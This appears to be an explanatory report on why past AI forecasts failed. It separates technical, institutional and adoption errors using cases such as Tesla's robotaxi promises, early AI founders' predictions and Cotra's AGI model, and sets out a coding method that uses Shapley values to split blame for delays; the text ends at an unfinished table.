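# Technical and Institutional Errors in Past AI Forecasts

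## What a forecast about AI claims and the two ways it can fail

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect work, politics and daily life. Researchers, company founders, investors and government advisers all make such forecasts, and many of the dates they have named since the 1950s have passed. Many of those forecasts were wrong. In some cases, the technology did not work as the forecaster expected. In others it did, but regulators, courts, professions, companies or the public responded in ways the forecaster had not expected. These two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart because most forecasts combine claims about what the technology will do with claims about what people will do.

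Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a mixed forecast of this sort at an investor event in April 2019. "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robo taxis for Tesla by next year," he said, as quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He added that Tesla would not have regulators' approval for these driverless taxis everywhere, but would have it somewhere. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* pointed out that he did not name the place, the rules or how far any application had got. The forecast relied on his claim that every Tesla then leaving the factory already had the hardware to drive itself and needed only a software update, according to Fortune (2019).

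The technical claim in a forecast is what a machine will do, how reliably, and by when. In Musk's forecast, it was that cars with Tesla's 2019 computer would carry passengers without a driver in 2020. The institutional assumption, often unstated, is how governments, regulators, courts, insurers, professions, unions or AI companies will respond. Musk stated his assumption that at least one regulator would give approval within the year.

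The technical claim, which Musk had made without hedging, failed. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the company's taxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without human monitors only in August 2026. In October 2026 Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for "next year", according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Musk conceded in April 2026 that the 2019 computer, which is in about 4 million cars, could not drive unsupervised. In December he added that its chip moves data to and from memory at about an eighth of its successor's speed, although the design had called for a third, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (凤凰网, 2026). His guess about regulators, which he had hedged, looks sound by comparison. Tesla's rival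 Waymo had a lead of some 200 million driverless miles by September 2026, on the figures in TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and it could not have driven them without permission.

### The chain from capability to effect

An AI system affects society only after several steps. The first is capability, which means the system can do the task outside the laboratory, reliably enough for the job. The second is permission, which may be a licence, a court ruling or the absence of a law against it. The third is adoption by people and firms, which takes money, demand and often a new way of organising the work. The effects that most readers of forecasts care about, such as those on wages, traffic, health or elections, come only after these steps.

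Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a well-known version of this chain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a decision to use the product) and diffusion (the wider spread, which may require firms, norms and laws to change). In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool running on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades even if the methods improve fast.

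Their scheme puts legal change in the last stage. For sorting errors, it helps to make permission a separate stage right after capability, because a driverless taxi needs a regulator's approval before it can carry paying passengers. For other products this stage hardly applies. A company could put a chatbot online without asking anyone, and lawmakers turned to it afterwards.

A forecast about any later link contains assumptions about all the earlier ones. RethinkX (2017), a think tank, forecast that by 2030, "within 10 years of regulatory approval of autonomous vehicles", Americans would travel 95% of their passenger miles in self-driving electric cars owned by fleets, and oil demand would plummet. The oil forecast depends on the fleets, the fleets depend on approval, and approval depends on a car that works. The wording also leaves unclear whether late approval would make the forecast wrong.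 It could be read as a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met, so that late approval merely moves the date, or as a prediction that approval would come around 2020, in which case late approval is an error.

Each uncertain link in a chain lowers the chance of the final effect. If a forecaster gives each of the four links an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of the final effect is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A forecast event also can't happen until the last of its requirements is met, and that requirement is called the binding condition. If a car is ready in 2024 and the law changes in 2027, the law is the binding condition and the taxis start in 2027 at the earliest.

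Even forecasts that seem to be only about AI capability can include claims about people. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive. She compared the computing power it might need with the computing power that would be available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes one of her inputs as how much companies would be willing to spend, which is a guess about what their leaders would decide. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes an older example. In 1993 the science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman machines were coming, partly because technology was accelerating and partly because people would stop at nothing to build such machines first. The second reason is a strong assumption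 about institutions, that no government or company would successfully hold back.

### Where each error begins and ends

A technical error is a mistake about whether or when a capability arrives, or what form it takes. This includes mistakes about reliability. If a car drives itself for a hundred miles and then needs human help, the forecast that it would work as a driverless taxi was wrong, and a regulator who refuses it a licence for that reason did not cause the error.

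Mistakes about form are easy to overlook because the forecast can still get the date right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He expected capable AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, in 2025, and thought developers would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents did arrive in 2025, but developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead, as Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

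An institutional error is a mistake about rules, or about how the bodies that make and apply them respond. An institution here is any body that sets the terms on which other people may use a technology. This includes legislatures, regulators and courts, as well as insurers, professional bodies with codes of conduct, and unions that bargain over what machines may do. AI companies are institutions when they decide who may use a model and for what. Social scientists often use the word for customs and habits too, but the narrower definition excludes public taste. If people do not want to ride in driverless taxis, that is a matter of demand, and their dislike becomes institutional only when it reaches a legislature or a licensing board. The same organisation can be an institution in one case and a customer in another. A health ministry acts as an institution when it licenses a diagnostic program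 and as a customer when it decides whether to buy one for its own clinics.

An adoption error is a mistake about cost, demand or the reorganisation of work, when the technology works and the rules permit it. Kokotajlo expected AI assistants that would play video games with their users. Processing the video turned out to be very expensive and the likely revenue small, and he told Collier that he should have done more sums on the business side. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, forecast in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, which is mainly a technical claim. He also said that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025, as Fortune (2016) reported. This second forecast depends on the first and adds a claim about adoption, that households able to hail a cheap ride will sell their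 cars.

Whether a forecast of AI adoption was wrong can depend on how one measures adoption. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making a product available to millions of people is different from getting them to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier cited a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, objects that arguments of this kind rest on "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure". An optimist who forecast that 40% of adults would use AI and that it would take up a tenth of working time would have been right only about the first.

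Some forecasting errors are hard to classify. Suppose a program reads heart scans as well as a cardiologist and a regulator has approved it, but hospitals don't buy it because insurers won't pay for it. A forecaster who expected insurers to pay made an institutional error, because an insurer's coverage rule binds every hospital it deals with, though the hospitals' decision not to buy because of the cost resembles an adoption error. If insurers did pay, but too little to cover the program's running costs, the mistake would be closer to an adoption error. If insurers refused to pay because trials found that the program didn't help patients, the error would be technical.

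A firm that buys new software without changing how it works will usually gain little. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, uses the electrification of factories as a precedent and separates the reorganisation of firms from changes to institutions, laws and norms. By that distinction, a forecast that overlooks the need to reorganise makes an adoption error, because the firm decides how to organise its own work. The exception is when a staffing law or union contract forbids the new arrangement. The distinction is less clear for public bodies. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the clear cost of not modernising it. An air traffic authority buys equipment, but politicians may set its budget and rules, and where those are the obstacle the error is institutional.

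An AI company may finish a model and not release it. If the company withholds it under its own safety policy or for fear of lawsuits, a forecaster who expected a release made an institutional error even though no regulator acted, because the company is setting the terms on which everyone else can use the model. If the model costs too much to run, the error is one of adoption. In both cases, a forecaster who predicted only that the capability would exist by that date was right. If the model fails too often at the task in the forecast, the capability has not arrived. Outsiders seldom learn which reason was decisive, so whoever scores the forecast may have to write "unknown".

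### Direction, and errors that cancel

A technical or adoption error makes the predicted date too early or too late. An institutional error overestimates or underestimates the response, and its effect on the date depends on the type of response. Expecting too little regulation usually makes the predicted date too early, and expecting too much makes it too late. The reverse is true for subsidies.

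Musk's robotaxis and Zimmer's prediction about car ownership fill two of the six cells in the table below, and the following three forecasts fill three more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 professional forecasters in a contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt underestimated how fast AI scores would rise on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Kokotajlo's story put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He also expected technology companies to keep steering political speech and to use AI to do it. They retreated from that role instead, though he told Collier he remains very unsure how much AI propaganda there is.

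| Type of error | Too early, or too much response expected | Too late, or too little response expected |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Musk: Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Steinhardt's forecasters: slow gains on MATH |
| Institutional | Kokotajlo: companies use AI to steer political speech | Kokotajlo: US chip controls in 2024, which came in 2022 |
| Adoption | Zimmer: private cars nearly gone from big US cities by 2025 | Kokotajlo: hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, where he now counts billions |

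Two errors in opposite directions can produce a correct forecast. Someone might forecast that driverless taxis will start operating in a certain city in 2026, reasoning that the cars will be ready in 2018 and the regulator will take eight years to approve them. If the cars are ready in 2024 and the regulator takes two years, the date is right even though both estimates were wrong, so the success is no reason to trust that person's next forecast.

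Cotra's model averaged several estimates of the computing power AGI would need. Some now look far too high and others far too low, but they cancel, so dropping them hardly changes the result. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether this was the method working as intended or good luck. Her errors about the rate of progress did not cancel, because several small ones and one big one all shifted the forecast date in the same direction.

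### Right about the machine, wrong about the institutions?

Many people suspect that AI forecasters tend to get the technology roughly right and the institutions wrong. This report examines whether that is the usual failure.

The main reason to expect technical forecasts to be more accurate than institutional ones is that engineering trends are steadier than politics. The computing power behind AI grew at a fairly constant rate for years through small steps by many engineers and firms, whereas a law may depend on one election or lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. In AI as Normal Technology, they cite Kokotajlo's 2021 story, whose technical predictions they found "eerily accurate" and whose social predictions they found mostly wrong about the direction of change. It is a good example, but it covers only one forecaster, and people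 discuss the story largely because so much of it came true. His social predictions were also not all bad. He predicted the chip controls, and he was too cautious about how many people would use chatbots.

The main reason for doubt is that many forecasters got the technology itself wrong. The best-known early predictions underestimated how hard perception, common sense and the necessary software would be, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By 2016, the complaint that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped was familiar enough for Muehlhauser (2016) to study past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and ask whether people should correct for it. Since about 2021, forecasters have often underestimated progress instead, as they did in Steinhardt's contests, where machine-learning experts underestimated it even more.

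Cotra's forecast reverses the expected pattern. She was about right on what companies would spend, but she assumed that algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods get more out of the same computing power, would be about 30% a year. The measured figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold in her model. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, gave 2043, and gives 2030 when the measured rates are used.

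The suspicion will also look stronger or weaker depending on which forecasts one collects. Predicting a test score requires almost no assumptions about institutions that could prove wrong, while predicting the end of private car ownership requires several.

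## Choosing past forecasts that can be judged

According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, people who argue about whether long-range forecasting works tend to list old forecasts that support their side, either ones that look prescient or ones that failed badly. Lists chosen this way can't show how often forecasts fail, or why. To find out, a researcher has to decide which forecasts to include before checking how any of them turned out.

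The collector chooses a source, such as one survey, one journal or everything one author published, then a period and an inclusion rule, such as "every forecast of what machines will be able to do that an AI researcher published between 1956 and 1973". The collector includes every forecast that meets the rule, even the dull and the correct ones, and copies each in its original wording, with its date and the passage around it. The collector scores only forecasts that state a date and an outcome an outsider could observe, and reports how many did not.

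The blogger Dan Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their old predictions. All of them had poor records. Luu also wanted accurate forecasters for comparison, but had to pick them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical of many AI forecasts, makes such grading easier by attaching "no earlier than" and "by" dates to his own predictions.

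### The early predictions in their own words

The AI predictions of the 1950s to 1970s show why the original wording matters. In the best known, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work ..." RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, while Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1985 or 1980. The prediction had not come true by either date.

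In the original passage, Simon separated what machines would be able to do from what they would actually do. He expected people and machines to divide the work by comparative advantage, with people keeping the tasks where the machines' lead was smallest. Those included work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. His technical claim, about what machines would be able to do, failed. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of failed predictions, quotes only that claim and leaves out his separate claim about jobs.

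Simon had made four other predictions in a 1957 talk, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell and reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

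Other early forecasters gave time frames. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be working on the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, said in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he was firmer, writing, "Within a generation, I am convinced, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the ..."

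The table shows how some of these forecasts fare under the rule.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Claim about institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 | Chess rules might bar computers |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | Hard to judge, since it does not say which critics or how many | None |
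| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work | 1980 | Missed | None |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people | "Within our lifetime" | Cannot fail, because of "may" | None |
| Good, 1962: machines work on the hardest science | 1978 | Missed | None |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect beyond machines | About 1997 | Missed | None |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 2004 at the latest | Missed | None |

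The table omits a famous quotation from *Life* magazine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser also found plain errors in the article, such as calling the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". Anyone collecting forecasts should leave out a quotation like this, or at least mark it as disputed.

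### Was AI always overhyped?

Mitchell (2021) wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that AI has swung between optimistic predictions and disappointment since the 1950s. She gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of technologies that proved harder to develop than many people expected. Chatbots that converse fluently reached the public in 2022.

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. One collection holds only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. Muehlhauser thinks a second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems,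 programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Some of these paid off, including one that configured computer orders and was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much.

Even in the peak years, the views of prominent optimists were not typical of the field. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore expected a longer timetable than Simon's.

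*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had found for it by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range and the median where the entry summarised several experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years or more. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

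Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of special skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They also tested the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later cleaned this collection. The project removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also added a few entries, leaving 65. The median forecast stayed at 2030, but the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. In the cleaned data, all six forecasts made before 1980 predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If early forecasters were no more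 optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%.

Several of the most prominent researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic about human-level AI, and their error was technical. But the typical computer scientist in 1972 was much more cautious, so the claim that AI was always overhyped is too broad. It doesn't fit later decades well either, especially since forecasters began underestimating progress around 2021. Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from the 65 collected forecasts, because about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

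### What distorts a sample

People remember and reprint spectacular failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 forecasts made between 1950 and 2025, and only failed forecasts qualified. Such a list also leaves out everyone who expected progress to be slower than it was, because a forecast of "not before 2050" has no deadline to miss. It can therefore include only the errors of people who expected progress too soon.

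Pessimists publish less and seldom give dates. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications offered no timetable for human-level AI. In 1963 Claude Shannon said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky's predictions at a 1961 panel and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Neither man named a year, so a sample of dated forecasts omits them both, though Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's expectations look reasonable in hindsight.

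AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains how a collection of forecasts can lean toward early dates without anyone intending it. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not mention AI at all, so a collector finds only the early dates. Even when both sides speak, a collector may record only one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original collection included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. By comparing surveys with public statements from similar people, AI Impacts estimated that such biases make the median public forecast too early by less than a decade.

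Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, researchers working specifically on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. The gap could also exist because the AGI researchers know something the others do not.

Some forecasters need money from their audience. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher, recalled in 1982 that when funding was scarce his colleagues became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Company executives have the same incentive. Musk, for example, made his 2019 robotaxi forecast to investors. A sample made up mostly of such statements would partly measure salesmanship, so the collector should record who made each forecast, who the audience was and what the speaker had at stake.

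Vague forecasts go unscored, which benefits the people who make them. Luu could not score the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions at all, and found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to grade. Scores also depend on how lenient the grader is. One admirer counted 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) as correct or nearly so, but when Luu graded the list the admirer had cited, the score was 7%.

If a sample of forecasts is collected before the predicted event happens, the only forecasts that can be scored are those that have already failed. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so no forecast of it could yet have proved correct or too late. Armstrong and Sotala could score only the 15 forecasts whose dates had passed, all of which were bound to be wrong. Using forecasts of smaller milestones that have already occurred, such as a computer beating the world chess champion, can reduce this problem.

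### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy relies on forecasts of ten years or more when it makes grants, so it wanted to know how accurate such forecasts usually are. It concluded that little can be learned from the historical record, partly because some forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" meant thousands of users or billions.

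Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. The researchers found two sources for checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but neither had figures for that year. Few old forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Most exercises also lack a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show how hard the questions were. In many cases no one planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be accurate.

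It is also hard to tell from old studies why one method did better than another, because few were experiments designed to find out, and it is unclear how far results from one kind of forecast apply to another.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts. Its scoring rule caused problems because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described which antennas the ground stations for deep-space communication would have in 1985, but it was scored as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Anyone collecting forecasts therefore needs to record whether each one gives a first date, describes a state of affairs in a given year, or claims that something will not happen, and to score it accordingly.

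### How the sample shapes the answer

The early AI forecasts can reveal many technical errors but hardly any institutional ones. The table's only statement about an institution is Simon and Newell's clause about chess rules, which was not tested by the deadline because no computer in 1967 could have beaten the champion. Good also made an unstated assumption about institutions. In 1959 he expected that once machines could design better machines, people would hand over all the problems of science to them and would no longer need to work. That outcome depends on governments and employers as well as engineers, but the machine did not arrive on time, so his assumption about them was not tested.

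People at the time also made forecasts about government and society, but these tend to be too imprecise to judge. In a 1962 book from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, quoted in an article that Symmetrical Data Security (2023) reposted, the social scientist Donald Michael predicted that within twenty years the problems of government would be "beyond the ken even of our college graduates". The prediction has a date, but its outcome is too vague for two judges to score the same way. A strict scoring rule therefore excludes many forecasts that could have shown institutional error, while easily admitting forecasts such as "a computer will be chess champion".

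Some studies separated the stages better. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) asked AI experts to predict when each of a set of imagined products would have a prototype and when it would go on sale. If the prototype came on time and the product came late, the capability forecast was sound and the delay was due to cost, demand or permission. Forecasts of when a service will open to the public, such as those in a collection of 67 driverless car timelines, also depend on more than capability.

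The mix of forecasts in a sample can greatly change the share of failures attributed to technical error. Suppose all failed capability forecasts fail for technical reasons, while failed forecasts about public services are split evenly between technical and institutional reasons. A sample of 90 failed capability forecasts and 10 failed service forecasts would show 95% technical error. With 10 capability forecasts and 90 service forecasts, the figure would be 55%, even though forecasters were equally good at each kind of question in both samples.

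## Deciding whether the technology or the institutions caused a miss

Someone has to decide why each forecast failed before anyone can say what share failed for technical reasons. Social scientists call this sorting "coding" and the person who does it a "coder." The coder takes every forecast through the same five steps.

1. Rewrite the forecast as separate dated claims about capability, permission and adoption, and mark any date that the forecaster implied without stating it.
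2. Find the date on which each claim came true, or note that it has not come true yet.
3. Find the binding condition, which is the claim that came true last.
4. Run the counterfactual test on each part in turn. Would the event have come on time if that part had gone as forecast and the others had gone as they really did?
5. Record each error as technical, institutional or adoption, with its direction and its size in years.

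Forecasters seldom give separate dates for the technology and the institutional steps. If someone says only that a driverless taxi service will open in 2020, the coder treats 2020 as the deadline for the car and the permit, since the service needs both.

### Evidence for each date

The date when the technology became capable is the hardest to establish. The coder needs a demonstration at the reliability the service requires, in the conditions it would face, so a drive along a rehearsed route with an engineer ready to take over doesn't count. The demonstration must also be long enough to establish that reliability. If a car drives *n* miles without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* times per mile, because a car that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a failure. An operator who can tolerate one failure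 in 50,000 miles therefore needs about 150,000 miles without a failure to show that the car is reliable enough.

Incident reports that companies must file with a regulator, or a trial by outsiders, are better evidence than a company's announcement, because the company can't choose which results to show. If neither exists, the first paid service without human backup usually gives the latest possible date for when the technology was ready. The coder can then record a range, such as 2021 to 2024, and run the remaining steps with both the earliest and latest dates.

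Permission is easier to date, because laws, permits, court rulings and insurers' coverage decisions carry dates. But it often comes in stages. A city may first allow tests with a driver on board, then tests without one, then paid rides, and the coder should use the stage that the forecast needs. If no rule ever blocked the technology, the permission claim was true from the start. The coder should also check where the forecast needs permission. Musk's forecast required approval somewhere in 2020, which is much easier to get than approval everywhere.

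To judge adoption, the coder looks for data on the quantity the forecast named, such as sales, passengers or hours of use. Orders and announcements show only that someone intends to buy.

### A worked example

Suppose someone forecasts in 2015 that a driverless taxi service will open in a certain city in 2020, expecting the cars to be ready in 2019 and the city to permit the service in 2020. Permission comes in 2022, through a general law that doesn't depend on any one company's car, and the cars are ready in 2024. The operator has money and customers, so the service opens in 2024, four years late. Capability is the binding condition because the cars are the last requirement to be met.

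The service opens on the later of the two dates, so the coder can work out when it would have opened under each combination of right and wrong assumptions.

| | Permission in 2020, as forecast | Permission in 2022, as happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ready in 2019, as forecast | Opens 2020, on time | Opens 2022, 2 years late |
| Cars ready in 2024, as happened | Opens 2024, 4 years late | Opens 2024, 4 years late |

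The service would still have opened two years late if only the cars had been ready when forecast, and four years late if only permission had come when forecast. Either mistake alone would have made the forecast fail, so the coder records both a technical and an institutional error, each as "too early".

The coder may also want to divide the delay between the two errors. The errors would have caused delays of four years and two years on their own, which add up to six, but the service was only four years late. The sum counts the first two years twice, because either the missing cars or the missing law alone would have held up the service then.

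The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, divides the total delay between the two errors without double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to measure what each player contributes to a group. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are the two errors. The coder starts from a fully correct forecast, adds the errors one at a time, and notes how much delay each one adds.

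If the technical error goes in first, the delay rises from zero to four years, and the institutional error then adds nothing. If the institutional error goes in first, the delay rises from zero to two years, and the technical error adds the other two. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- technical error: (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 years
- institutional error: (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 year

The shares now add up to the actual delay of four years. Going through the delay year by year gives the same split. Either error alone would have kept the service closed for the first two years, so each accounts for one of those years, and the technical error alone accounts for the last two.

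Project managers have a similar problem when several contractors run late and must share the cost. *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) describes the rule that the example uses. For every group of activities, the rule calculates the cost if only those activities had overrun and the rest had gone to plan, and then takes the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the full cost, and an activity that finished on time is charged nothing. A late activity can also be charged nothing, as in one of the paper's examples, where an activity took twice as long as expected but the chain of work it belonged to still finished by the deadline. In the taxi example, if the cars had been ready in 2020 instead of 2019, the forecaster would have been a year out about the technology, but this would not have delayed the service. The coder should therefore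 record the size of each error separately from its share of the delay.

Gonçalves-Dosantos and his co-authors also extend the rule to plans that give a range of durations, which helps with forecasts that give a range of dates. In their example, two activities run side by side in a project with a deadline of six time units. The first was equally likely to take any time from 0 to 10 units, and the second any time from 2 to 8. Both took seven, so the project finished one unit late. A rule that uses only the expected duration, which was five for both, would split the blame equally. Their rule assigns about 0.32 of the unit to the first activity and 0.68 to the second, whose planner had claimed to know more. By the same logic, a forecaster who said permission might take up to ten years deserves less blame for a given delay than one who gave a narrow range.

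A split such as "three years technical, one year institutional" looks more exact than it is. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), which covers several ways of assigning responsibility for an effect, the number may have no meaning of its own even when it ranks the causes correctly. The split is best read as showing only that the technology was the larger problem.

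### Where the procedure strains

The counterfactual test can give a strange answer when either cause alone would have delayed the service. Suppose that the cars and the law had both arrived in 2024. Correcting only one of the two dates leaves the opening in 2024, so a coder who blames an error only if removing it would have brought the service forward would blame neither. The Shapley value more sensibly gives each error two years. The binding condition is also a poor guide here. If the cars were ready in May and the law passed in June, the law was binding, but by only one month out of four years. A coder who must choose a single label should be able to choose "both" in such cases.

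A more common difficulty is that regulators are often slow because the technology is unsafe. The table assumes that the city would have passed its law in 2022 regardless of how safe the cars were. Suppose instead that it waited because the cars kept crashing in trials, and that it would have given permission in 2020 if the cars had been safe in 2019. Then the situation in the top right cell, in which the cars are ready but permission is late, would never have happened. If the cars had been ready when forecast, permission would have come on time too, so the technical error accounts for all four years. Regulators have also reacted to crashes of real driverless cars.

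The coder can separate technical from institutional errors by comparing what the regulator required with what the forecaster predicted. If the forecaster predicted cars as safe as an average driver, the city required that, and the cars fell short, the error was technical. If the cars met that standard but the city wanted them to be ten times safer, the forecaster misjudged the city. The same is true if the city had adequate evidence and took three years to review it. A regulator's published reasons help, though officials may cite safety when they are really worried about taxi drivers' jobs.

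Some regulators approve each product separately and start their review only when a company applies. In that case, the coder should compare how long approval took with how long the forecaster expected it to take, instead of comparing the dates. Suppose a forecaster expected self-driving cars in 2019 and approval in 2020, but the cars came in 2024 and approval in 2025. Approval came five years late, but it took one year, as forecast, so the whole delay is technical.

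Rules can also slow the technology. Self-driving cars improve partly through driving on public roads, so a city that forbids trials may delay their development. A company may also stop work because it concludes that permission will never come. The coder then finds that the capability never arrived, which looks like a technical error, although the company might have succeeded if it had expected a fair hearing. Budgets, internal documents and the company's statements at the time can show why it stopped. If companies in a country with permissive rules also failed to build the car, the rules were probably not the main obstacle. Without such evidence, the coder should record the cause as "unknown".

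The definition of the capability may also shift after the forecast. "Driverless" can mean that no human helps the car, or only that nobody sits in it, even if someone in an office gives it instructions. If the cars in the taxi example met the looser definition in 2021, and the law still came in 2022 and the service in 2024, the missing cars alone would have delayed the service by one year and the missing law alone by two. The technical error's share would then be half a year and the institutional error's one and a half. The coder would have to attribute the remaining two years, between the law and the opening, to adoption. The looser definition cuts the technical error from three years of the delay to six months, even though the events in the city are the same.

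### "Right about the technology" as an excuse

A forecaster who missed has an interest in using the looser definition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a project, lasting almost twenty years, in which he asked experts on politics and economics to rate how likely each of three outcomes was, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. When the results were in, many of them argued that their misses should not count.

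LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven of these defences. The table explains each in plain words, with an invented example of how the person who forecast the taxi service might use it.

| Defence | The taxi forecaster's version |
|---|---|
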